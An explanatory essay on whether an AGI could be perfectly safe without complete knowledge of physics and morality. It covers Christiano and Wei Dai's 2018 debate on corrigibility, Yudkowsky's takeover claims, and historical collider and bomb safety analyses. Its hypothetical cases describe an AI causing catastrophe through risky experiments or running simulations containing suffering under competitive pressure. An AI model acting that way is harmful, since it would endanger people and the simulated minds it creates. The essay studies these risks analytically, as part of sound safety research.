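# Whether an AGI could be perfectly safe without complete knowledge of physics and morality

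## The argument and what it means by "perfectly safe"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people or better. Unlike a chess program, an AGI would work across many fields, including ones nobody had prepared it for. AGI safety research is the study of how people could build and use such a system without a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale that nobody can repair. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed, in a physics journal, the field's proposals for doing this.

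Much of this research deals with AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want. But a system with perfectly good goals could also do terrible damage because it did not know something. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, remarked that a perfectly safe AGI would have to understand physics completely and know every moral fact that might matter. He took this to mean that "this system is not perfectly safe" is a nearly empty criticism, and that anyone who thinks a system is dangerous should say how dangerous it is, or what it is more dangerous than.

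### The exchange of April 2018

Christiano was working on a way to train powerful AI systems under human supervision. Roughly, a person (the overseer) breaks a hard task into smaller ones and gives them to copies of an AI that has learned from the overseer. The person and the copies together can do more than the person alone. A new AI then learns to imitate the whole group, and the cycle repeats with more capable copies.

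Christiano relied on corrigibility, the disposition to stay open to correction and not to take power from the operator, rather than expecting an AI built this way to know everything its user cares about. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argued that an AI can have this disposition while its understanding of the user's values is still rough. Even a rough understanding is enough to predict that people do not like being lied to, and that someone who presses the off button wants the machine off. Such an AI would also expect its user to want it to understand those values better, so its errors should shrink as it develops. Christiano contrasted this with the view of many futurists that "any false move leads to disaster", though he granted that some mistakes clearly do.

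Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the philosophy of AI, doubted in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that the training method could preserve corrigibility at all. He compared being helpful to translating. A good translator knows far more than she can put into words, and she can use that knowledge only when she sees the whole sentence. If the sentence is split into fragments and each goes to a different helper, that knowledge is lost. When Wei Dai examined how he tries to help someone, he found that he builds a model of the person, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the request against the person's morals and the need to keep them in control. He does most of this through judgement that he cannot inspect. An overseer who handles only small fragments would therefore be too literal. Larger fragments would preserve the knowledge, but they would also give a harmful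 input more room to corrupt the human overseer, on whom the whole method depends.

The remark about perfect safety came in the comments under that post. Another commenter had argued that a corrigible AI is safe only if it can tell which of its decisions are momentous, so that it knows when to ask first. Christiano replied that an AI might overlook the moral importance of a decision and destroy a great deal of value without being incorrigible. Wei Dai then objected that the AI starts with a "brain" very unlike a human one and has to learn to model its user while it operates, which seems to take superhuman speed or intelligence. Wei Dai argued that the AI is either dangerous or not generally useful until it has that ability, so at roughly human level the approach would either not work or not be safe yet.

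Christiano rejected this if "dangerous" meant unacceptably dangerous. He agreed that his approach would not produce a perfectly safe AGI, but he called that claim "quite weak", because perfect safety would require, among other things, "a perfect understanding of physics and of all potentially relevant moral facts". He presumed that Wei Dai meant something stronger, either a quantitative claim about the degree of safety or a comparison with some other technique. Wei Dai replied that he meant substantially more dangerous than a typical human assistant. Christiano did not think this followed either, because there were considerations on both sides.

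The thread must have begun by the first week of April 2018, since Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, published on 7 April, grew out of it. Christiano (2018) used "aligned" only for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds.

### The argument in numbered premises

Christiano made the argument in one sentence in a comment thread and left most of the steps to the reader. With those steps filled in, it runs as follows.

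1. A system is perfectly safe only if there is no possibility that it makes a catastrophic misstep, that is, takes an action that causes a catastrophe although it did not intend one.
2. Some actions would be catastrophic because of physical facts that an agent may not know.
3. Some actions would be catastrophic because of moral facts that an agent may not know.
4. An agent that lacks such a fact may take the action that the fact makes catastrophic.
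5. No AGI will have all of these facts.
6. Therefore no AGI will be perfectly safe.

A moral fact here is whatever makes a moral judgement correct. Some philosophers think such facts hold independently of anyone's attitudes, and others think they depend on what people would value after enough reflection. The argument works with either view.

Premises 1 to 4 give the claim in Christiano's original comment, that perfect safety would take complete knowledge. He added premise 5 later in the thread, writing that we "almost certainly" will not build an AI that knows every potentially relevant fact about our preferences, the world or logic. Premise 5 is a forecast with some room for doubt, so the conclusion is too. Including logic widens the argument, because an agent can know the laws of nature without having worked out what follows from them.

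Two qualifications limit the argument. Christiano's phrase "amongst other things" means that he treats complete knowledge as necessary for perfect safety, but not sufficient. An AI that knew everything could still have the wrong goals. The argument also requires less than "a perfect understanding of physics". The agent needs to know only the facts that bear on catastrophes it could cause, so a gardening robot doesn't need to understand the interior of neutron stars. But this helps only so much, because it takes some knowledge of physics to tell which gaps are harmless. For example, a physicist in 1890 could not have said which unsolved problems in physics were relevant to bombs.

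Premise 4 needs the most scrutiny. An agent that does not know a mushroom is poisonous may eat it, but it may also dislike mushrooms and leave it alone. The conclusion follows only if "may" in premise 4 has the same sense as "possibility" in premise 1, and these words have several senses. Two cases help distinguish the senses.

### The experiment case and the simulation case

In the experiment case, a well-meaning AI runs a physics experiment that is deadly for reasons no one knows. Christiano mentioned this kind of accident in the thread to explain why he wanted a narrow meaning for "alignment". An AI might accidentally blow up the world while doing physics, and he did not want to classify progress in fundamental physics as alignment research just because it might prevent that.

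In the simulation case, a well-meaning AI runs simulations that contain suffering no one has recognised as suffering. For example, to predict how people will respond to a new policy, it might model them in such detail that the models themselves have experiences. It might run millions of these models, put them through famine and war, and delete each one after recording the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for serious wrong done to minds inside a computation.

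The thread's two versions of the simulation case differ in what the AI suspects. Wei Dai imagined an AI that is generally good at inferring its user's wishes but fails to infer that the user objects to mindcrime. Christiano imagined one that understands consciousness no better than people do and whose moral uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that its degrees of confidence match how often it turns out to be right. Under pressure from competitors, it takes the risk and runs the simulations, and people later conclude that the suffering in them was a catastrophe. Caution might have stopped the second AI from running the simulations, but it wouldn't have helped the first, which had no doubts to act on. The experiment case divides in the same way, depending on whether someone had thought of the deadly mechanism and judged it unlikely, or nobody had thought of it.

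In the experiment case, the AI gets the physics wrong and so mispredicts what will happen, but in the simulation case it may predict every step of the computation correctly and still not know that anyone is suffering, or that the suffering matters morally. Measuring the hardware further would not obviously help.

Both cases also count against the optimism in *Corrigibility*, which depends on people noticing errors and correcting them. The experiment may leave nobody to do this, and people may see no reason to do it after the simulations.

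### Four meanings of "perfectly safe"

Someone who calls an AI system perfectly safe could mean any of the following.

- The factual reading: the system never in fact causes a catastrophe.
- The modal reading: the system would not cause a catastrophe in any possible circumstances.
- The probability reading: on our evidence, the probability that the system causes a catastrophe is exactly zero.
- The proof reading: someone has proven that the system will not cause a catastrophe.

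The argument fails on the factual reading. An AI that knows nothing about the deadly mechanism in the experiment case could still be safe throughout by luck, either because nobody ever asks it to run that experiment or because it runs only others that happen not to be deadly. For the argument to work, premise 4 would have to be that an agent without the relevant fact *will* eventually take the fatal action, and ignorance alone does not imply that. A misstep may become likely given enough time and enough missing facts, but that is a claim about probability, and it requires an estimate of how likely the misstep is. The factual reading is also of little use to a designer, since nobody can check whether a system meets it until the system has finished its work.

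#### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

A system can also be safe because it does nothing. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sarcastically suggests a sponge to anyone who merely wants an object that does nothing dangerous, since a sponge is "very passively safe". He adds that building a sponge does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

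If a system's safety depends only on the harm it causes, the sponge is a counterexample to the claim that perfect safety requires complete knowledge. It knows no physics or ethics, and it will not run the experiment or the simulations. An AGI that its owners never switch on would be another counterexample. The argument must therefore be about AGIs that act, and anyone who wants such an AGI has already accepted giving up some safety for what it can do.

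If failing to prevent a catastrophe also counts as unsafe, then doing nothing is no longer safe. The sponge would fail this standard because it couldn't stop an asteroid. Knowledge alone wouldn't be enough either, since an AI that knew the asteroid's path to the centimetre but couldn't deflect it would also fail. Perfect safety would take enormous power as well as complete knowledge, and Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that this power is itself the problem. He argues that an AI able to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI would also be able to kill everyone, and would be harmless only as long as its design kept working. He compares such a system to a nuclear core that needs active upkeep to prevent a meltdown.

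The term "catastrophic misstep" is clearer if it covers only what an agent does, and disasters that it fails to prevent are counted separately. There is good reason to count them, because one of the errors Christiano listed in the 2018 thread is an AI that overlooks a moral argument for speed, develops too slowly, and leaves half the value of the universe unrealised. He also noted that an AI under no competitive pressure would not need to do anything risky, either in physics experiments or in its own thinking. Much of the danger of ignorance therefore comes from situations in which waiting would lose a lot.

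#### In any possible circumstances

On the modal reading, whether an AI with incomplete knowledge can be perfectly safe depends on what we allow to vary. Suppose first that the laws of physics and the moral facts stay as they actually are, and only the AI's situation changes. The AI may still be safe in every situation, either because the laws allow no deadly experiment that it could carry out or because its habits happen to keep it from carrying one out. It would again be safe by luck, but the luck would now lie in how the world works and how the AI happens to behave, rather than in the course of events.

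If the unknown facts can vary as well, so that every answer the AI cannot rule out counts as a possibility, then luck is no longer enough, and the AI has to be safe whichever answer is true. It can often manage this without complete knowledge. An AI that does not know whether an experiment is deadly can decline to run it, which is harmless either way as long as nobody urgently needs the result. Recognizing which decisions need this caution does not take great learning either. Christiano made this point in the thread with the example of a binding agreement that constrains everything an AI will ever do. Working out which such agreements are good might take incredible sophistication, but it takes very little to recognize that signing one is a serious matter.

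The argument does hold when every option would be harmful on some answer. Suppose an AI is running a vast computation and has to decide whether to continue. If the minds inside it are flourishing, stopping would kill them. If they are in agony, continuing would torture them. The AI has no evidence favouring either answer and no time to find any. Let *p* be the probability that it stops. Its evidence is the same in both cases, so *p* is too. If the minds are flourishing, the chance of a catastrophe is *p*. If they are in agony, it is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. Unless the AI learns which answer is true, there is a possible case in which it has at least an even chance of doing something terrible, whatever rule it follows.

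So on the modal reading, premise 4 holds if it is amended to say that an agent that lacks a relevant fact may cause a catastrophe *if it faces a choice in which each option would be catastrophic under some possibility it cannot rule out*. How often an AGI would face such choices is an empirical question that can't be answered from the wording of the argument.

#### Probability zero

A reasoner who keeps an open mind never reaches a probability of exactly zero by learning from experience. The reason is in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

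P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Let H be the hypothesis that a planned experiment is deadly, and E the evidence so far. The left-hand side is the probability of H given E. It is zero only if one of the two factors in the numerator is zero, which means that either the reasoner gave H no chance at the start or E could not have occurred if H were true. An open-minded reasoner gives every hypothesis that might be true some probability, however small, which excludes the first case. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this policy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. The second case is also rare, because past experience almost never rules out a hypothesis about something new in this way.

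Suppose that the reasoner initially gives H a one-in-a-million chance, and that H implies disaster in half of all experiments of a certain kind. If twenty such experiments pass without incident, each halves the odds on H, and its probability falls to about one in a trillion. No number of further experiments would bring it to zero. Now suppose instead that H implies disaster only above an energy that no one has tried. This hypothesis predicts the twenty safe results as firmly as ordinary physics does, so its probability stays at one in a million. A careful reasoner in the experiment case faces this second kind of hypothesis, and only independent grounds, such as a theory that excludes the mechanism or observations of similar events in nature, could lower its probability.

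A dogmatic reasoner can arrive at a probability of zero by assuming it at the outset, but that zero reflects the reasoner's assumption and is not evidence about the AI. People also round very small probabilities down to zero. This is often sensible, but it relies on a numerical threshold, which they should state.

The conclusion that no AGI will be perfectly safe is therefore true on the probability reading, but it doesn't need premises 2 to 5. The probability depends on our evidence, so the obstacle is our doubt about the system, and the system's own ignorance hardly matters. Even if an AI had complete knowledge of physics and morality, we could not be certain that it did, or that its hardware would never fail, so the probability of a catastrophe would stay above zero. The sponge is not perfectly safe in this sense either, since an open-minded person has to give some minute probability to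 its carrying an unknown and lethal mould. This supports Christiano's complaint about weakness better than his own reason does, because a criticism that applies to every object gives nobody grounds for preferring one AI design to another.

#### Proof

Someone other than the AI can prove it safe with respect to a fact it does not know. For example, engineers who know that an experiment is deadly can withhold the equipment from an AI that does not know this, and prove that the AI will never run the experiment.

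If no one knows the relevant fact, a proof of safety has to hold whichever way the fact turns out. When the AI always has a harmless option, such a proof is possible in principle, because one could prove that the AI always takes that option. When the AI has to choose whether to continue the computation full of minds, no such proof exists, for the reason given in the calculation with *p*. The argument is therefore as strong on the proof reading as on the modal reading with the unknown facts left open.

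Another limit is that a proof about an actual machine starts from a mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, and the proof cannot itself establish that the description is accurate. An engineer with such a proof can be confident in the system to the extent that she has good reason to trust the description, but she should still not put the probability of a catastrophe at zero. Even an AI that knows everything could not be proven safe without any assumptions, but the argument does not rule out the weaker goal of proving safety under stated assumptions.

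### Whether anyone asks for perfect safety

In his restatement of the argument, Christiano wrote that anyone who speaks of "safe AI", "aligned AGI" or "friendly AI" must have in mind something milder than perfection, under which an AI makes reasonable trade-offs. For example, it would weigh the value of learning more about its user's preferences against the drawbacks of asking, and the risk of catastrophe against the drawbacks of inaction. He added that no one, including himself, had yet offered a convincing definition of this kind, and he thought there might be no clear line between success and failure.

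Wei Dai proposed calling an AI "X% aligned" if, with infinite computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest value that is physically feasible. Christiano objected that this measure leaves out too much. An AI with infinite computing power could consider every possible theory of physics and make the best decision given all of them, so ignorance of physics would hardly affect its score. The problem that began the discussion, an AI's poor model of its user, would also disappear. Yet both problems remain serious for any AI that people can actually build. One might add that infinite computing power would not provide infinite evidence, so an AI that had considered every theory could still be unable to tell which was true, and could still run the wrong experiment after deciding as well as anyone could.

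Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered another definition in the thread. He wanted a way to use AGI for at least some ambitious, high-impact things without inadvertently causing anything terrible, as judged by the operator's explicit and implicit preferences. A sponge doesn't meet this definition because it can't do anything ambitious. In the simulation case, Bensinger assumed that the people involved could agree to keep well away from anything resembling mindcrime, even if they disagreed about its exact boundaries. Christiano replied with his list of errors, which included the AI that runs its simulations under competitive pressure, and asked whether Bensinger would count them as failures of alignment. Christiano himself would not. Bensinger's policy of keeping well away would be harder to maintain if a competitor were willing to go closer.

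Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also looks for a milder definition. He distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it and from handling it without gaining the main benefits of superintelligence. Avoiding it in the long run would mean that no one ever builds superintelligent AI agents. He concedes that his use of "solving" is somewhat unusual, since it does not presuppose AI systems that share human values. Under his definition, as under Bensinger's, an idle AI would not count as a success.

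Yudkowsky, though a pessimist about alignment, expressly does not insist on perfection. In the essay on MIRI's site he says that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he is not talking about provable alignment, matching exact human values, or "an absolute certainty of an AI not killing everyone". He would accept an AGI that carried out one sufficiently powerful task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks that anyone who could make the death of everyone less than roughly certain could bring the risk below five per cent with only a little more effort. He also thinks the problem can be solved in principle. He believes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work.

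Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore doesn't depend on whether the premises about physics and moral facts are true. He claims that, with present methods, the chance of everyone dying is close to one, which is the kind of probabilistic claim Christiano asked for. Christiano thinks the chance is much lower, and no argument about perfect safety could settle their disagreement.

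## The physical premise: catastrophes that follow from unknown physics

The second premise of Christiano's argument is that some actions would be catastrophic because of physical facts that an agent may not know. People have never had complete knowledge of physics, but they have still run experiments that some feared would be catastrophic. In the 1940s, physicists had to decide whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and since 1999 others have had to decide whether particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Their reasoning gives some idea of how much physics an agent needs to know to avoid a catastrophe.

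### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942 about eight physicists were working in Berkeley on the theory of nuclear weapons when Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide violently enough can turn into carbon and oxygen and release a lot of energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make more nuclei react, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Nautilus, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, later recalled a similar worry about the hydrogen in the oceans.

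Hans Bethe, who later headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, told this story in a 1991 interview. Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. While Robert Oppenheimer went to warn Compton, Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He said that at the first test, in July 1945, he was completely certain the air would not burn. He worried only that the bomb might fizzle because of a part he had helped design.

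Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. They compared the energy that nuclear reactions would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other at such temperatures, so the three made deliberately alarming assumptions, for example that nuclei react about as often as their size allows. Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, as the extract in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* shows.

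Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more guarded than Bethe. Writing after five atomic bombs had gone off, they admitted a remote possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They added that further work was "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The odds that people often quote for this episode come from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton. She reported that he had approved the test after calculations put the chance of disaster slightly below a certain figure. Horgan gives that figure as one in three million, while Inside Science gives three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all. LA-602 contains no such probability, since it compares energies. The physicist Max Tegmark has nevertheless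 named a "Compton constant" for AI after the figure.

The other calculation underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the designers made this error in a hard science, knowing that the stakes were high.

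Castle Bravo was a much smaller disaster than the catastrophes in Christiano's argument, but it shows that an accident can come from failing to work out what a known theory implies. The designers understood the relevant theory but applied it too narrowly. A final theory of physics would have helped them only if they had also worked out what it implied for lithium-7, and a good measurement of that one reaction would have been enough without a final theory. Knowing all the laws of physics is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to avoid an accident.

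### What people feared from colliders

Physicists built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started, some people feared that it would create a black hole. As Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. Wilczek then wrote a formal review with Jaffe, Busza and another colleague. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* examined three mechanisms by which the collider might cause a disaster.

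The first was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A mass M squeezed into a region of size R becomes a black hole when 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Even assuming that all the energy of a collision ends up in the smallest available space, the reviewers got only 10⁻²² for this ratio. They also explained why the total energy of a collision is a poor guide to its danger. A batter hitting a fastball releases far more energy than any single collision in a collider, but spreads it over a far larger volume.

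The second was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its state of lowest energy. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance could tip a small region into a lower state. The region would then grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The reviewers spent most of their effort on strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks as well as the lighter up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. A dangerous strangelet would convert the nuclei it touched into more strange matter, until it had converted the planet. This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, a collider could make one, and the lump had a negative charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely, especially the last two. Because strange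 quarks are heavier than the others, a lump tends to have too few of them and therefore a positive charge.

Wilczek's argument about black holes assumed that gravity at very short distances is as weak as ordinary theory implies. Some theories with extra dimensions of space imply instead that gravity becomes strong at energies the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva could reach. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions in this way. His arithmetic was correct, but it relied on a piece of physics that he had no particular reason to doubt in 1999.

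### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists therefore wanted an argument that would hold even if their theories were wrong. They found one in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been hitting the Earth since it formed. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) applies this argument to the LHC.

1. The LHC collides protons that each carry 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV). A cosmic ray hitting a proton at rest needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to produce an equally energetic collision, and some cosmic rays carry a thousand times more than that.
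2. Each square centimetre of the Earth receives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays per second. Over the whole surface and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² of them.
3. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was due to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its working life. Nature has therefore already run the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth.
4. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface and has been through about a billion such programmes. All the stars in the visible universe together have been through about 10³¹.
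5. The Earth, the Sun and the stars are still there, so collisions of this kind do not destroy them.

This argument doesn't depend on any theory of strangelets, black holes or the vacuum, so it would apply equally to a danger that nobody has imagined. But it holds only if the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones in every respect that matters, and the speed of the products differs. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, whatever it makes keeps moving at enormous speed and may pass straight through the planet. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a product can come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

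Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close this gap. They expected any black hole at the LHC to evaporate almost at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but they assumed for their analysis that it would not. If it had an electric charge, it would slow down in matter much as other charged particles do. The Earth could stop one with a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun could stop much heavier ones, so their survival is evidence that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It might hit about one particle while crossing the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is not evidence that neutral black holes are harmless.

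Giddings and Mangano studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such objects. How fast a trapped black hole grows depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun died. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. At each uncertain step, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in a star, which is the worse case for safety.

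To assess the danger from strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues looked to the Moon, which has iron on its surface and no atmosphere to shield it. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei from space have hit lunar iron about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator without turning the Moon into strange matter. This argument fails if dangerous strangelets are produced only from gold nuclei, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked instead at collisions in open space, where a slow strangelet would eventually end up in a new star and make it explode. Their argument could also fail, since the strangelet might decay before reaching a star but last long enough to do harm on Earth.

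Dar and his co-authors accepted that somebody can always invent a hypothesis to defeat such an argument. They claimed that RHIC was safe "beyond reasonable doubt", which they distinguished from certainty. Jaffe and colleagues added that inventing a way round the evidence doesn't make a dangerous strangelet more likely, which seems right. Still, the evidence from nature depends on some physics, because one has to judge which differences between the Moon and a collider are relevant.

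#### Correcting for the fact that we are here

The survival of the Earth has another weakness as evidence. Even if such catastrophes were common, any observers would live in a place that had so far escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this objection to the earlier reviews in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* and calculated a bound that accounts for it.

For black holes and strangelets, Tegmark and Bostrom could use objects whose destruction we would have survived, such as the other planets and very old stars. Vacuum decay was harder, because it travels at the speed of light and we would see it only as it killed us, so they used when the Earth formed. Suppose that catastrophes strike any given region once every τ years on average. The chance that the region escapes for t years is then e^(−t/τ), which falls quickly if τ is short. The Earth formed rather late, 9.1 billion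 years after the Big Bang. If τ were short, hardly any region would have lasted long enough to produce a planet so late, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, which would make the Earth's late formation a strange coincidence. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years, so the rate is at most about one catastrophe in a billion years.

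That bound covers natural events. To get one for accelerators, they divided it by a thousand, because the RHIC review estimated that nature would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would. This gave a risk from accelerators of at most 10⁻¹² a year.

The physicist Adrian Kent found a fundamental error in the version published in *Nature*. His *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* points out that the Earth's age is evidence only about catastrophes that can ruin a region both before and after its planets form. Asteroid impacts don't qualify, because they can't destroy a planet before it exists. This objection has little force against vacuum decay, which would prevent later planets from forming. In the extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom rely on the Earth's age mainly for that case, and they thank Kent for spotting loopholes. Kent's other objection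 is harder to answer. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC review supports a factor of only ten, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. He also doubted that even 10⁻¹² is reassuring when the loss would include every future generation.

### When the safety argument is wrong

These reviews produced some extremely small numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano cited a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference that the LHC would make a dangerous black hole. Ord and his co-authors, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. An expert's calculation gives the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound, but people deciding whether to run the experiment need the overall probability, including the chance that the calculation is wrong.

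Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, and never with both. So the probability of X is the probability of "X and A" plus the probability of "X and not A". Each of these is a conditional probability multiplied by the probability of its condition, which gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

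Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, so P(X | A) = 10⁻⁹. The argument looks solid, and we give it one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, we think disaster unlikely, and we put that at one in a thousand as well. Then:

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's estimate were 10⁻⁴⁰, or even zero, the risk would barely change.

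One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. The strangelet calculation by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz has around 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of an error at each step gives about a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere in the calculation. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case had ignored observer selection.

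The other number, the chance of disaster given that a safety argument is wrong, is much harder to defend. Nobody has a good way to estimate it, and the answer is proportional to it. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the LHC. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. People have found several flaws in collider safety arguments, including the one about black holes and the one about observer selection, and none turned out to conceal a real danger. This is some evidence that the number is small, but it comes from a handful of cases, and we could not have been here to record a case in which the danger was real and the experiment went ahead.

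Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid everything, even though no argument for the safety of dropping a pencil is infallible. Nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also show that a second safety argument lowers the total risk if it can hold when the first fails. Giddings and Mangano in effect offer three arguments: black holes should evaporate; if they don't, they should keep their charge and get stuck in the Earth or the Sun; and if they do neither, dense stars show that they are harmless. All three would have to fail before the LHC could do any damage.

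The same formula applies to an AI that checks its own experiments. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors in the calculation, the model of the situation and the underlying theory. A very capable AI should make fewer calculation errors than people do, and it might well have noticed that lithium-7 was missing from the model. Thinking harder helps less with errors in theory. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because he knew nothing of radioactivity, which heats it from within. He could hardly have discovered radioactivity by reasoning better from the same evidence.

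### Why familiar actions don't need a final theory

The strongest reply to Christiano's premise is that physics does not have to be complete to be reliable. People can safely boil water without a theory of quantum gravity. Physicists explain why with effective field theory, which describes what happens at low energies without requiring knowledge of what happens at high ones. If an undiscovered heavy particle takes an energy M to create, its effects on a process with a much lower energy E shrink with the ratio E/M, usually as the square. A chemical reaction involves about 1 electronvolt per molecule. A particle just beyond the reach of the LHC might take 10¹³ electronvolts to create, so its influence on the reaction would be roughly 10⁻²⁶.

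Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher, argued in a 2021 paper, *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, that the laws behind everyday life are completely known. There are certainly particles and forces left to discover, but an interaction strong enough to affect a person or a table would also let colliders produce the particle responsible, and they have not found one. Any undiscovered particles must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting with ordinary matter to affect everyday life.

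If Carroll is right, an AI does not need perfect physics to avoid unknown *forces* in a kitchen, a factory or a chemistry laboratory. But his argument barely covers surprising consequences of the laws we already know. The lithium-7 reactions behind the Castle Bravo surprise, for example, lie well within the physics he counts as complete, as does all of biology. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, because immune systems might fail to recognize them. Such bacteria would involve no new law of physics and have no natural precedent.

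Vacuum decay is also hard to rule out using effective field theory, because a theory that accurately describes small disturbances of the present vacuum need not reveal whether a lower-energy one exists. Natural precedent is more useful than theory for assessing this danger. Jaffe and colleagues cite a calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that protons have often collided at energies above 10⁸ TeV somewhere in our observable past, about seven million times the energy of an LHC collision.

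### Conditions that nature has not produced

Effective field theory gives some protection when an AI experiments at ordinary energies, and natural precedent gives some when it reproduces common cosmic collisions. The remaining danger is in experiments that have neither. An AI might pack high energy into a larger volume than any cosmic-ray collision does, or hold exotic matter still when it always moves fast in nature. RHIC was a mild example, since it created very high energy densities over an unusually large volume with hundreds of quarks at once. Jaffe and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that the laws of physics do not break down bizarrely in conditions only slightly different from those already explored. That assumption gets weaker as the differences grow, and a machine designed by an AGI could create very different conditions. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound does not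 apply in general to disasters that become possible only through new technology.

An AI could avoid much of this risk by declining any experiment for which it finds no close precedent, which requires far less than complete knowledge of physics. Unlike a policy of avoiding only suspected dangers, this rule would protect even against mechanisms that nobody has thought of. It would not make the AI perfectly safe, because the AI might overlook a relevant difference between an experiment and its precedent. Physicists noticed some of the relevant differences between cosmic ray collisions and collider experiments only after years of argument. The AI would also miss whatever it might have learned from the experiments it declined.

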